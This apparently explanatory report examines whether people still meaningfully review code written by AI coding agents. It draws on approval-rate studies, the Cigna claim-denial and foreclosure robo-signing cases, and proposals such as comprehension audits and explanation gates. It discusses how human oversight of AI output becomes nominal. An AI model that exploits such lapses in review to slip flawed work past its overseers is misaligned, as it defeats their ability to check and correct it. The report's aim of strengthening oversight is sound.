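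Among people who reviewed several agents, approval of Copilot, Devin and Codex rose by 8.7 to 9.8 percentage points. These similar increases suggest that the reviewers changed rather than any one agent, unless the agents improved at about the same pace. Among all repeat reviewers, only the increase for Copilot was clearly distinguishable from zero.

The main argument for habituation is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues reason that people who had only gained justified trust would approve more but keep inspecting as closely. However, approvals leave less to comment on even if effort never changes. Between the earliest and latest tenths, the share of reviews that did not approve the change fell by a fifth, from 72.1% to 57.6%. If only those reviews contained comments, and each contained as many as before, comments per review would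 also have fallen by 20%, close to the actual 22%. Some approvals surely include comments, so the shift towards approval probably explains less than this, but it could explain much of the decline.

The approval rate is also a share of reviews, not of pull requests. If a reviewer comments on a pull request in two reviews and approves it in a third, the rate is one in three. If a better agent needs only one round of comments, the rate rises to one in two, even though the reviewer approves the pull request in both cases.

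Habituation is therefore possible, but the evidence for it is weaker than Yu and colleagues suggest. Data on defects found after merging would help settle the question. If better code explains the trend, approved changes should contain fewer defects than before, whereas habituation alone would let more defects through. Both could also be happening at once.

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and inspecting long runs of approvals a second time. A long run by itself is weak evidence of carelessness, because a reviewer who rightly approves 95% of changes has a 36% chance of approving any given 20 in a row.

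#### The language of the comments

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (September 2026), by two of the same researchers and a colleague, used the same reviews to test whether comments became vaguer as reviewers gained experience, as might be expected if they were paying little attention. It measured the variety and predictability of the words in 10,104 comments, how often the comments referred to specific pieces of code, and whether they asked a question or called for a particular change. None of these measures declined with experience. The average comment had 17.6 words in the earliest tenth and 17.5 in the latest.

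The reviewers wrote fewer comments, but these were about as specific as before. This is some evidence that they were still reading the changes they commented on. It doesn't show that they read the others, because a reviewer who approved most changes unread and examined a few properly would leave the same record.

The researchers did find a subtler change when they used a language model to compare the meanings of comments. Each reviewer's later comments differed more from their earlier ones than they would have if the same comments had been put in random order. This doesn't necessarily mean reviewers became less careful. Comments written in the same week often concern the same code, and shuffling breaks up those clusters, so some change would appear even if a reviewer's habits stayed the same.

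The paper nonetheless proposes this drift as a way to monitor habituation. Its best classifier, which predicted whether five consecutive comments came from the later half of a reviewer's record, scored 0.74 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Answering "later" every time would score 0.71. Even a perfect classifier would only have identified late comments, not careless reviews. The language also gave no early warning, since changes in approval tended to come before changes in how technical the comments were.

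### Stable coverage with fewer comments per line

Bodkin and colleagues give the clearest example of nominal coverage holding steady while a sign of inspection depth declined. They studied 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026. They identified AI-written changes by traces such as an agent's name in the commit record, so some changes they class as "non-AI" were probably written with AI too.

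We can also use their monthly counts to calculate how long the reviewed changes were and how many comments each received. The table leaves out 42 accounts that submitted changes in bulk.

| | Early 2024 | Non-AI, June 2026 | AI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes with human review | 78% | 79% | 71% |
| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
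| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

In June 2026, non-AI changes received 46% as many comments per thousand lines as non-AI changes had in early 2024, and AI-written changes received 36% as many. Bodkin and colleagues detected no AI-written changes in early 2024, so the 36% does not measure a decline in how people reviewed AI-written code.

Longer changes account for more than half of the fall in comments per line for non-AI code. Comments per change fell by about a quarter, while the average reviewed change grew by almost two-thirds. In June 2026, reviewed changes received about 1.1 comments each for both AI and non-AI code, so the gap in comments per line between the two comes entirely from the size of the changes. The number of comments per change does not show that reviewers cared less about AI-written code.

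#### The accounts that submit in bulk

Coverage looks less stable when the 42 bulk accounts are included, falling from 76% to 68% of all merged changes. These accounts' share of merged changes rose from about 5% in early 2024 to 15% in the second quarter of 2026, while the share of their changes that people reviewed fell from about half to 20% in June 2026. An organisation can therefore keep its usual review rate for ordinary contributors while a growing share of its code comes from bulk accounts, whose changes are reviewed less often.

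This decline came from repositories that were not active throughout the study. In the 332 repositories that were active throughout, coverage of all merged changes rose from 76% to 78%, while comments per thousand lines on non-AI changes fell to 52% of their earlier level. These repositories are better evidence that comments fell while coverage did not, because newly added projects can't explain the difference.

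#### Why fewer comments need not mean less reading

The line count includes files that a program generated and code copied from other projects, which reviewers seldom read. If AI tools add more of these files, comments per thousand lines will fall even if people read the rest as carefully as before. The comment count leaves out the summary a reviewer can write at the end and anything said in a meeting or chat.

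Automated reviewers may also be writing comments that people once wrote, since a person has little reason to repeat a remark that an agent has already made. In the projects where Duma and colleagues compared AI-written and human-written pull requests, agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the AI-written ones and 56% of those on the human-written ones.

Duma and colleagues classed about a quarter of people's comments on AI-written changes as commands to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Excluding those and commands to other automated tools, people made 0.43 comments per AI-written pull request and 0.74 per human-written one, although they took part about equally often. The lower count doesn't necessarily mean less thorough review, because telling an agent to fix a bug may require as much reading as explaining the bug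 to a colleague. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

None of this shows that reviewers kept up with the longer changes. If they spent the same time on each change as in early 2024, they had 39% less time per line in June 2026. In the earlier hypothetical example, where five minutes gave a 31% chance of finding a flaw, the same drop in time per line would lower the chance to 21%. To keep the time per line constant, reviewers would have needed to spend about 65% longer on each change. Some may have done so, but we can't tell from their comments.

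Even in 2026, only 20% to 26% of merged changes outside the bulk accounts had a human comment on a specific line. People reviewed nearly four-fifths of the changes, so about seven in ten reviews left no such comment to analyse.

### Polished code and wary reviewers

Agarwal and colleagues studied what practitioners say about why reviewers behave as they do, which records of reviews can't show. They gathered 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads and used a language model to label passages in a sample of 3,100. They then used the results to build a theory of how AI changes review. The theory links 26 factors, including workload, depth of review and code quality.

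One of its hypotheses concerns "surface plausibility", meaning that AI-written code is usually tidy and follows familiar conventions even when it is wrong. Experienced reviewers have learned to treat messy code as a warning, so tidy code may lead them to read less closely and miss more errors. One practitioner said that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Another hypothesis is that distrust of AI makes reviewers read more slowly and find more.

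In the earlier formula, the first hypothesis means that polish shortens the time a reviewer spends looking. Polish could also make a flaw harder to recognise once the reviewer reaches it, in which case more time would help less. The experiment by Wen and colleagues fits this second explanation better, because evaluators did not spend less time on the more convincing programs.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose that shallow review makes later reviews worse. Reviewers learn how a system works partly by reading changes to it, so when a heavy workload makes them skim, they understand the system less well and become worse at reviewing the next change. If so, detection would not recover immediately when reviewers got their time back.

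Agarwal and colleagues stress that these are hypotheses. People who write about code review online may have strong opinions or something to sell, and some of the articles may be AI-written. A claim that many articles repeat could reflect common experience or just be a popular talking point.

The survey in *Plausible Is Not Enough* suggests that wariness of AI-written changes is widespread. Of the respondents, 64.9% initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them. If they could not resolve a doubt in time, 43.9% would usually block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. When reviewing AI-written code, 55.2% relied mainly on their own reasoning through critical cases, compared with 28.5% for human-written code. For AI-written changes, 29.3% named unclear ownership as a reason to pause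 a review, about twice the share for human-written ones.

These answers can be consistent with the rising approval rates, even though some of the people invited to take the survey were reviewers from the dataset that Yu and colleagues used. The survey asked people to compare two kinds of author, not to describe how their habits had changed. A reviewer can start out very suspicious of AI-written code, relax over several months and still consider themselves stricter with it than with a colleague's work. Respondents may also have been describing how they review when they have time.

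### What AI laboratories publish about their own reviewing

Open-source projects are an imperfect guide to AI companies, where agents do more of the work and the review records are private. The companies do publish figures on how their staff use agents. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work as of August 2026. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. The definition doesn't require the person to examine the result closely enough to understand it before approving it.

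OpenAI and Anthropic also report how often people intervene in an agent's work. Bodkin and colleagues consider this rate the closest published substitute for a measure of understanding. But a person may intervene because they read the code and found a mistake, or only because the program crashed. A falling intervention rate is as ambiguous as a rising approval rate, since agents may need less correction or people may have stopped checking their work.

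Some employees of AI companies describe reading very little code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has described a series of steps in adopting AI and said Anthropic was at the third and moving towards the fourth. At the third step, software reviews the changes and people step in only for exceptions. At the fourth, hundreds or thousands of agents work at once, and Claude starts most of them. These individual accounts don't show how common such habits are. If people look only at exceptions, their chance of finding a flaw depends first on whether the software flags it.

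Bodkin and colleagues found that no leading laboratory publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what agents produce. They suggest starting with the logs of people's work with agents, which could show how often and for how long staff inspect the output, how far they question it and whether they change it. Such logs would give a closer measure of active review time than anything in the public GitHub records, but they would not show how many flaws people miss.

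## Documented cases of approval without examination, and the legal tests

Review logs usually don't show how closely anyone looked, and the rising approval rates for agent-written code are hard to interpret for the same reason. In two American cases, journalists, lawyers and government inspectors obtained enough internal records and testimony to compare signatures with the work actually done. One involved doctors at the health insurer Cigna who signed refusals to pay for treatment, and the other bank employees who swore to the contents of foreclosure papers.

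### Cigna's claim denials

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds. The insurer Cigna employs doctors called medical directors to do this. In March 2023 the non-profit news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that these doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time.

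The denials came through a system called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses it accepts for each test or treatment. If the diagnosis on a claim isn't on the list, software marks the claim for denial, and a medical director signs off on a batch of such claims at once. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." The item under review is a proposed denial, and a flaw is a denial the patient didn't deserve. A doctor signed every denial, so nominal coverage was 100%.

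Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a lawsuit over PXDX, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't offer another. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before signing.

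Cigna's monthly scorecards count the PXDX cases each doctor handled, so the time spent per case can be roughly estimated without relying on the disputed average. One doctor had 121,000 cases in the first two months of 2022. Even if she worked forty eight-hour days and did nothing else, she had less than ten seconds for each. Former Cigna doctors said these counts were all denials, and Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about them. Ten seconds may be enough to compare two codes, but not to read a patient's file. Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes as the expected time for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance, according to a later ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group. That is 200 times the reported PXDX average, and medical directors still complained that they couldn't do a good job in that time.

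Time per item can make a batch review look shallower than it is. If fifty claims pair the same test with the same diagnosis, a doctor who knows the policy can check the rule once and apply it to all fifty. That check might find a mistake in the list, but it would miss any patient whose circumstances the codes leave out. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D, and Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. The second doctor seems to have consulted the records and still reached the wrong decision, so opening the file would not have corrected every bad denial.

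#### How many denials were wrong?

The speed of the reviews doesn't show whether the denials were correct. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed PXDX, said it was meant to stop payment for care that Cigna considered unneeded or even harmful. If the list was accurate, most of the denials could have been correct under Cigna's policies even though nobody had read a file.

Reversals on appeal would be further evidence of whether denials were wrong, but Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial. Suppose that 80% of those appeals succeeded and that every appeal was decided correctly. We would then know that 4% of all denials were wrong and 1% were right, but the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 4% to 99%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we could not assume that 80% of the other denials were wrong too. Appeals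 are even rarer across American health insurance more widely. PBS News Hour cites federal data showing that insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that patients appealed about 0.2% of them.

Cigna's internal documents explain why the reviews were so short. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for one nerve test without review. It estimated that adding the test to the PXDX list would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which involved a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. A proper review would therefore have cost more than it saved. Cigna could afford to pay or deny these claims without reading them, but state rules required a doctor's review only for denials.

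### Robo-signing

In 23 US states and other jurisdictions, a lender has to go to court before it can take the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. The lender usually supports its case with an affidavit, a sworn statement of how much the borrower owes. Judges routinely decide these cases without a trial, so they rely on the signer having checked the affidavit.

Lawyers in foreclosure cases discovered that some people who signed affidavits had not checked the facts in them. A team leader at Ally Financial, questioned under oath in December 2009 and June 2010, said he signed 400 affidavits a day without checking them against the bank's records. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which insures many mortgages, then had its inspectors examine five large servicers, the companies that collect mortgage payments. The HUD Office of Inspector General's *A Summary of the Foreclosure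 and Claims Process Reviews* (2012) defines robo-signing as signing documents automatically, without verifying the facts in them.

The table gives some of the speeds the inspectors found, including two from American Banker's *Government Reports Detail Pressure on Foreclosure Workers* and National Mortgage News' *HUD Audits Detail 'Robo' Behavior on FHA Loans*. The last column assumes people did nothing but sign for eight hours, so the real times were probably shorter.

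| Servicer | Documents per person | Most time available for each |
|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | Up to 600 a day | 48 seconds |
| Ally | 400 a day | 72 seconds |
| Bank of America | Target of up to 50 an hour | 72 seconds |
| Citi | 60 to 200 a day | 2.4 to 8 minutes |

These times alone don't prove that nobody checked. A practised clerk might check a name, a date and a balance against a computer screen in 72 seconds. Mortgage News Daily's *OIG Audit* reports that one signer at Bank of America spent two to three minutes on each document.

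The signers' own statements show that many of them approved documents without examining them. In a deposition reported by HousingWire, a Wells Fargo employee who signed up to 500 papers a day said she verified only her name and title. The HUD Office of Inspector General interviewed 22 signers for its *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), and most said they had checked only that their name was typed correctly. The few who verified the figures signed very few affidavits. People seldom invent admissions like these, especially in front of their employer's managers and lawyers, who attended some of the interviews at Wells Fargo's insistence.

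The inspectors also looked at 21 loans and concluded that someone had signed the affidavits for all of them without verifying the facts. The inspectors call the sample "nonstatistical", but if it was a fair one, at least 87% of the bank's foreclosure affidavits were probably signed without verification.

A manager at Wells Fargo planned to have her staff read and verify every affidavit for two weeks, to show how many people the work needed. Within days the backlog was so large that senior managers noticed and ordered her to stop. The bank had evidently staffed the department on the assumption that nobody would read the documents. In 2008 it had asked signers to set aside 30 minutes a day for them, and signers often received more than 100 at a time, which left less than 18 seconds for each.

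More time would have helped only some of the signers. Wells Fargo gave people the title "vice president of loan documentation" just so that they could sign, and most said they had neither the training nor the experience for it. In the search formula, their *a* was low as well as their *t*. Notarization added no check either. State laws require a notary to watch the person sign, but notaries at the bank stamped up to 1,000 documents a day without seeing anyone sign them, and some stamped documents that nobody had signed.

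#### Few wrong foreclosures, but unreliable amounts

The Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS's *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011) covers about 2,800 files that four federal banking regulators checked at 14 servicers. The regulators, too, found that signers often had not checked the documents. Yet the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, and the servicers had the papers they needed to foreclose. Only a limited number of the foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy or was keeping to a trial repayment plan.

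Rubber-stamping was therefore widespread, but the most serious flaw it could have let through seems to have been rare. The amounts owed were less reliable, at least at one bank. According to American Banker, HUD's inspectors looked at 36 foreclosure cases at JPMorgan Chase and found that the bank could document the debt in only four, and the amount was wrong in three of those. The regulators' wider review found only a few fee errors, and servicers undercharged as often as they overcharged. Missing documents and wrong fees are different problems, and four cases are too few to give an error rate.

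The regulators may also have missed some wrongful foreclosures, because they did not examine each loan's full payment history. A borrower could look seriously behind because the servicer had recorded earlier payments wrongly. The regulators chose some files because borrowers had complained and others by judgement, and said the sample was too small to reliably estimate how many foreclosures should have been stopped. Instead, they ordered each servicer to hire an independent firm to look for borrowers who had been harmed.

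These cases can't show how common approval without examination is elsewhere, because journalists and investigators pursue the ones that look scandalous. The foreclosure review is less selective than the Cigna investigation, since regulators chose the 14 servicers by market share. Together the servicers handled about two-thirds of all mortgages, and regulators found serious weaknesses at every one, but the review covered only one industry during a surge in foreclosures. Insurance executives told ProPublica that systems like PXDX had existed in various forms across their industry, but they gave no figures.

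### How the law tells a review from a signature

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The first substantial ruling was the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). When ruling on such a motion, a judge assumes the patients' factual claims are true and decides only whether they would amount to a breach of the law.

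The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors used the PXDX algorithm to make the denials. But the court held that the plans' plain wording does not let an algorithm decide while a medical director merely "pushes the button". California law also requires that any refusal of care as medically unnecessary come from a licensed physician or other health professional who is competent to evaluate the clinical issues. The court reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

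Logged time therefore mattered in this ruling, whereas the radiology lawsuit over viewing time was settled before a jury could consider it. But the court used the 1.2 seconds only to infer who, or what, had made the decision. It set no minimum review time, so an insurer can't tell from the ruling whether twelve seconds or two minutes would be enough.

The patients also did not have to show that their denials were wrong to pursue this part of the case. The court dismissed their separate claim for the unpaid benefits because, according to Cigna's summary, they could not point to anything in their plans that required payment. Their claim that Cigna had broken its promise of a doctor's review survived, and it could lead to an order to change the process. However, the patients still had to show that their own claims had gone through that process. Cigna presented evidence that every PXDX denial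 comes with a distinctive letter, and three of the six original plaintiffs lost this part of their case because they had not received one.

No court has yet decided how Cigna's doctors reviewed the claims. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies even that PXDX is an "algorithm". A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August left two named plaintiffs. Twelve days later, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and proposed 29 October as the date for the plaintiffs to ask to represent other patients. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

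The standards in the two cases differ in how much they specify, but none sets a time.

| Standard | What it asks for | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna plan terms | A medical director decides medical necessity | Whether the doctor or the software decided |
| California law on denials | A competent health professional makes the denial | Qualifications, and who decided |
| California rules on claims | A "thorough, fair and objective investigation" | Nothing specific |
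| 2012 foreclosure settlement | The signer has reviewed reliable evidence of the default and the right to foreclose | Which records the signer opened |

Maryland's rules are similarly general. They require insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible. The state's regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it hard to comply.

US law on Pap tests shows that legislators can set numerical limits. Its limit of 100 slides a day is easy to enforce, but the same number has to suit every slide and reader. A general standard can be adapted to each case, but people may not learn whether they met it until after a dispute, as at Cigna.

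The foreclosure settlement takes a middle course by specifying the evidence to be reviewed. Five servicers agreed to it with the Justice Department and 49 state attorneys general in February 2012, at a cost of $25 billion. Signers must confirm that they have reviewed reliable evidence, including the status of the loan and the required information about who owns it. An auditor can check whether someone opened those records more easily than whether a review was "thorough".

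Even when signers check the figures, people can disagree about what counts as evidence. Wells Fargo began training its signers to verify affidavits in October 2010, but the HUD Office of Inspector General remained concerned because the signers compared some figures with a screen of compiled data instead of the underlying books. If the screen showed a wrong figure, a signer could check the affidavit against it carefully and still swear to the wrong amount.

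## Review methods that make reviewers show what they examined

Under the foreclosure settlement, signers must review particular records, but someone can open a record without understanding it. Some review methods therefore require the reviewer to produce something, such as an answer, a test case or an explanation, that would be hard to produce without studying the work.

### Active design reviews

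David Parnas and David Weiss devised one such method at the US Naval Research Laboratory, on a project to redevelop the flight software of the Navy's A-7E aircraft. Their 1985 paper, *Active Design Reviews*, describes how reviews usually went before that. Reviewers received a mass of documents three or four weeks before a large meeting and read what they could, which was often very little. Many were administrators with no training in software development. Anyone who hadn't followed the design could avoid embarrassment by saying nothing.

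Parnas and Weiss largely replaced the meeting with questionnaires. The designers wrote questions that a reviewer could answer only by using the design document, and each reviewer got the questions and sections that suited their expertise. For the part of the software that handled the aircraft's devices, an expert on each device checked whether the designers' assumptions would hold for any likely replacement. An avionics programmer checked whether those assumptions matched the functions in the design. The designers then read the answers and met the reviewers, who might have to defend their answers.

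The wording of the questions affects whether reviewers have to read the document to answer them. One question was "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" To answer it, a reviewer has to find and name the assumptions. If the designers had asked whether any assumption justified the function, a reviewer could have said yes without opening the document.

The same technique would work for AI-written code. Suppose an agent writes a function that charges a customer's card and retries if the payment service doesn't reply. A passive question would be "Does this function handle failed payments correctly?" An active one would be "If the service charges the card but its reply gets lost, which line prevents a second charge?" The reviewer must either name a line or discover that there isn't one. A correct answer is evidence that they understood at least this part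 of the code.

Reviewers' answers are evidence only about the parts the questions cover. Designers who overlook a problem are unlikely to write a question about it, so Parnas and Weiss also asked a few people to review the design as a whole. The risk of missing such problems is probably greater when the agent that wrote the code also writes the questions. Questions can also focus on too small a part of the change. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), reviewers can often assess maintainability from the changed lines alone, but need to understand the entire change to tell whether it has functional defects.

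The same paper proposes an AI agent that answers reviewers' questions about a change, whereas in an active review the reviewers answer the questions. The agent could save reviewers a lot of time, but they would no longer have to show that they had worked anything out.

Parnas and Weiss say that their method finds many more errors than a conventional review, but they give no counts, so this is their impression.

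### Perspective-based reading

In perspective-based reading, each reviewer reads the work from the viewpoint of one kind of person who will depend on it, and writes down something that person would need. At Bosch Telecom, researchers had reviewers take the role of code analyst or tester. The code analyst wrote a description of what each function does and compared it with the specification. The tester devised test cases, worked out by hand what the code would do with each, and compared the results with the specification.

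*An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) tested perspective-based reading against a one-page checklist of 27 questions, such as whether the types of variables are correct. These questions are passive because a reviewer can answer yes to all of them without showing how they know.

Sixty professional developers took part, 20 in the original study and 20 in each of two replications. The developers came in groups of ten that depended partly on their schedules rather than on random assignment, which made the study a quasi-experiment. Every developer used both methods, on different programs of 375 to 915 lines, and half of the groups used the checklist first. An experienced colleague had planted defects in each program, and the analysis included 8 to 16 per program. The researchers put the developers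 into pairs and counted the different defects that each pair had found before discussing them. With perspective-based reading, each pair had one analyst and one tester.

| Run | Effect size | Extra share of defects found with perspectives | Minutes per person, checklist | Minutes per person, perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 1.46 | 13 points | 115 | 146 |
| First replication | 0.81 | 9 points | 119 | 133 |
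| Second replication | 0.97 | 15 points | 168 | 151 |

The effect sizes are in standard deviations, adjusted because each pair served as its own comparison. They average 1.08, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. The gains in percentage points, which come from the unadjusted figures, are easier to interpret. Pairs found 58% to 78% of the defects on average, depending on the run and the method, so a gain of 9 to 15 points is worthwhile. The first replication's result could be due to chance (P = .10), but the three results together almost certainly are not.

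In the second replication, developers using perspectives found more flaws despite spending less time on average, so extra time does not explain the gain. The difference in time could be chance. In terms of the search formula, the method seems to have helped reviewers come across flaws sooner, recognise them better, or both.

Some of the gain may also have come from giving the two reviewers different jobs. Two people with the same checklist are likely to find many of the same defects, while an analyst and a tester look for different things, so the second person adds more. Laitenberger and colleagues drew their conclusions from pairs, so their results don't show how much a single reviewer would gain from writing test cases. They also didn't include the developers' usual way of reading code, so the study doesn't show that either method beats it. Both perspectives also depend on a trustworthy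 specification, but the only specification for an AI-written change may be the few sentences somebody typed to the agent.

Giving reviewers a structured task doesn't guarantee that they will find more defects. Laitenberger and colleagues review experiments on related methods, with mixed results. In an experiment at NASA, reviewers who used perspectives found more defects than those who used NASA's own method, but only in some requirements documents. In defect-based reading, each reviewer answers questions about one class of defect. Several experiments favoured it, but two with students did not confirm the advantage, possibly because the students had too much to learn at once. In another student experiment, people who read without any method found more defects than people who followed questions about a system's inputs, files and outputs, though differences in experience may have distorted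 that result.

When asked which method was easiest to use, 34 of the 60 developers at Bosch chose the checklist and 11 chose perspective-based reading, although the latter was the better method. During the course, the researchers checked the test cases and descriptions to make sure that people had followed the method. Reviewers might well go back to an easier method if nobody on their team does these checks.

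### Comprehension audits

Asking every reviewer for written answers takes a lot of time when a company merges thousands of changes. Bodkin and colleagues propose that frontier AI companies use comprehension audits, which examine a sample of the work much more thoroughly by testing whether the people responsible for it understand it.

An audit covers a "contribution", such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained, which may include many pull requests. The auditors, preferably from outside the company, first study the contribution without telling the team. They then call a meeting on such short notice that the team can't fill the gaps in its knowledge beforehand.

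The meeting resembles an oral examination and might last up to ninety minutes. Team members may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to analyse it or compose answers. They must also say when an answer depends on something they learned after finishing the work, because the audit tests what they understood at the time. How much they have to know depends on the subject.

| Tier | Subjects | What the team has to show |
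|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the software, how the team worked | At least one member can answer any question adequately |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | At least one member can show that they considered the matter properly |
| Limited | Internals of AI models, root causes of their behaviour | No more than the field as a whole understands |

The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass sets a deadline for closing a gap in a less important area. A single critical gap or a general pattern of poor understanding is enough for a failure. The team must then stop developing the contribution, and the company may not release anything that depends on it until auditors verify that the team has closed the gap. A unit that keeps failing loses its authority to release work, and the company must withdraw the affected releases.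 The team can appeal, but the halt stays in force during the appeal.

The proposal describes a possible audit through a fictional case. A team has built software that tries out many versions of a model, ranks them and passes the best one to other teams. Colleagues have reviewed every pull request. The team leader explains the design well and says that the ranking excludes any trial that stopped early. When the auditor asks to see the code that does this, a colleague finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed trials, so an unfinished trial could win. Nobody knows whether that has already happened, and the team fails the audit. The auditor's request works like an active question because the team can't answer it with just a yes.

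#### How many audits are enough?

If a share f of all contributions would fail an audit, the chance that n randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have a 99% probability of finding at least one failure. With a rate of 5%, the company needs 90 audits for the same probability. Bodkin and colleagues therefore suggest that when failures are rare, auditors look for warning signs instead of relying on chance alone.

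The formula assumes that failures are independent and that the auditors never pass a team that should fail. If they missed half of those teams, they would need 35 audits instead of 17. Even 17 passes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 16%, at the 95% confidence level.

#### Objections

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits, which they expect to take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. Each audit would therefore take roughly 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours, which is little for a large AI company but far too much to repeat for every change. The pilot would measure how much time audits take and whether auditors agree with each other. It couldn't show whether the audits work, as Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge. If nearly every team passed, that could mean the teams understand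 their work or that the questions are too easy.

The limited tier deals fairly well with the objection that every team would fail because nobody fully understands how large AI models work. A harder problem is that employees could become scapegoats for a company that makes them approve more than they can follow. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the team is responsible as a group, and that a failure must not lead to discipline or a poor performance review. But a failed audit can hold up a release, and coworkers will know whose team caused the delay, so it would be hard to keep a failure from affecting anyone's career.

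Auditors who depend on a company for income or access may also hesitate to fail its teams, and competition may tempt companies to weaken the audits. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer to address both problems with outside rules, including mandatory audits by auditors the company doesn't choose. They respond to the suggestion of leaving the checking to AI by saying that nobody has shown that AI review can adequately replace human understanding.

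Teams might also cram before a meeting. They would understand their code better afterwards, but the result would then be weak evidence about the many contributions that nobody audits. The proposal therefore relies on short notice and follow-up questions.

### Quizzes and explanations before approval

Automated questioning can happen much more often than questioning by auditors. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) tested an "explanation gate" with 78 novice programmers. One group wrote code by hand, another used an AI model freely, and a third used the same model but had to explain each sizeable piece of its code before adding it to the program. A second AI model scored each explanation from 1 to 5. If the score was below 3, the window stayed locked and displayed two or three guiding questions,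 and the participant had to try again.

A participant scored 1 for only restating what the code does, such as saying that clicking a button adds a course to a list. To score 3, the participant had to explain how the parts interact and why the code works.

The two groups with AI produced equally good programs, and both did better than the group without it. Afterwards everyone had 30 minutes to do a maintenance task without AI. The failure rate was 77% among those who had used AI freely and 39% among those who had passed through the gate. If the three groups were of equal size, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 14 to 63 percentage points, so the benefit is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

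Sankaranarayanan also cites a randomised study by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those with AI help scored 17% lower on understanding the ideas, reading code and debugging. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, participants who asked the AI follow-up questions and requested explanations kept their understanding better than those who handed the whole task to the AI. But they chose to ask, so they may have been more interested in learning.

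A quiz is easier to mark than an explanation. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), an experiment on reading code with AI help, participants answered four multiple-choice questions about each piece of code, on topics such as its structure or what it would do when run. They could still see the code but could no longer use the AI, and they had two to three minutes to answer. The time limit made it hard to skip the reading and look up the answers during the quiz.

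People may also read differently when they expect a test. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) described its study to participants as one of code quality and efficiency, partly to keep them from studying the code unusually hard before the comprehension questions. A company that announces a quiz on every change wants people to read more carefully. But if it quizzes them on only a few changes and warns them in advance, it will overestimate how well they understand the rest.

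#### Answers from an AI

A reviewer who has to answer a question to show what they examined can paste it into a chatbot and copy the answer, and a second AI model that grades the answer may not be able to tell. In *Who Pays the Review Cost*, 59.5% of respondents described asking submitters of AI-written code for things such as the human reasoning behind the change, disclosure of AI use and a clear human owner before starting a review. But an AI can write the reasoning too. One respondent in *Plausible Is Not Enough* wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

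Comprehension audits require people to answer questions aloud to someone who can ask follow-up questions. For everyday changes, a colleague could ask one unexpected question in a short conversation. This takes less time than an audit, and it is harder to use a chatbot to answer than it would be with a written form.

A forced delay before approval requires no written answer, so a reviewer can't have an AI write one. But the delay guarantees only that time passes. A reviewer can spend it on something else, just as a doctor can wait out the minimum withdrawal time in a colonoscopy without looking carefully.

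#### Time

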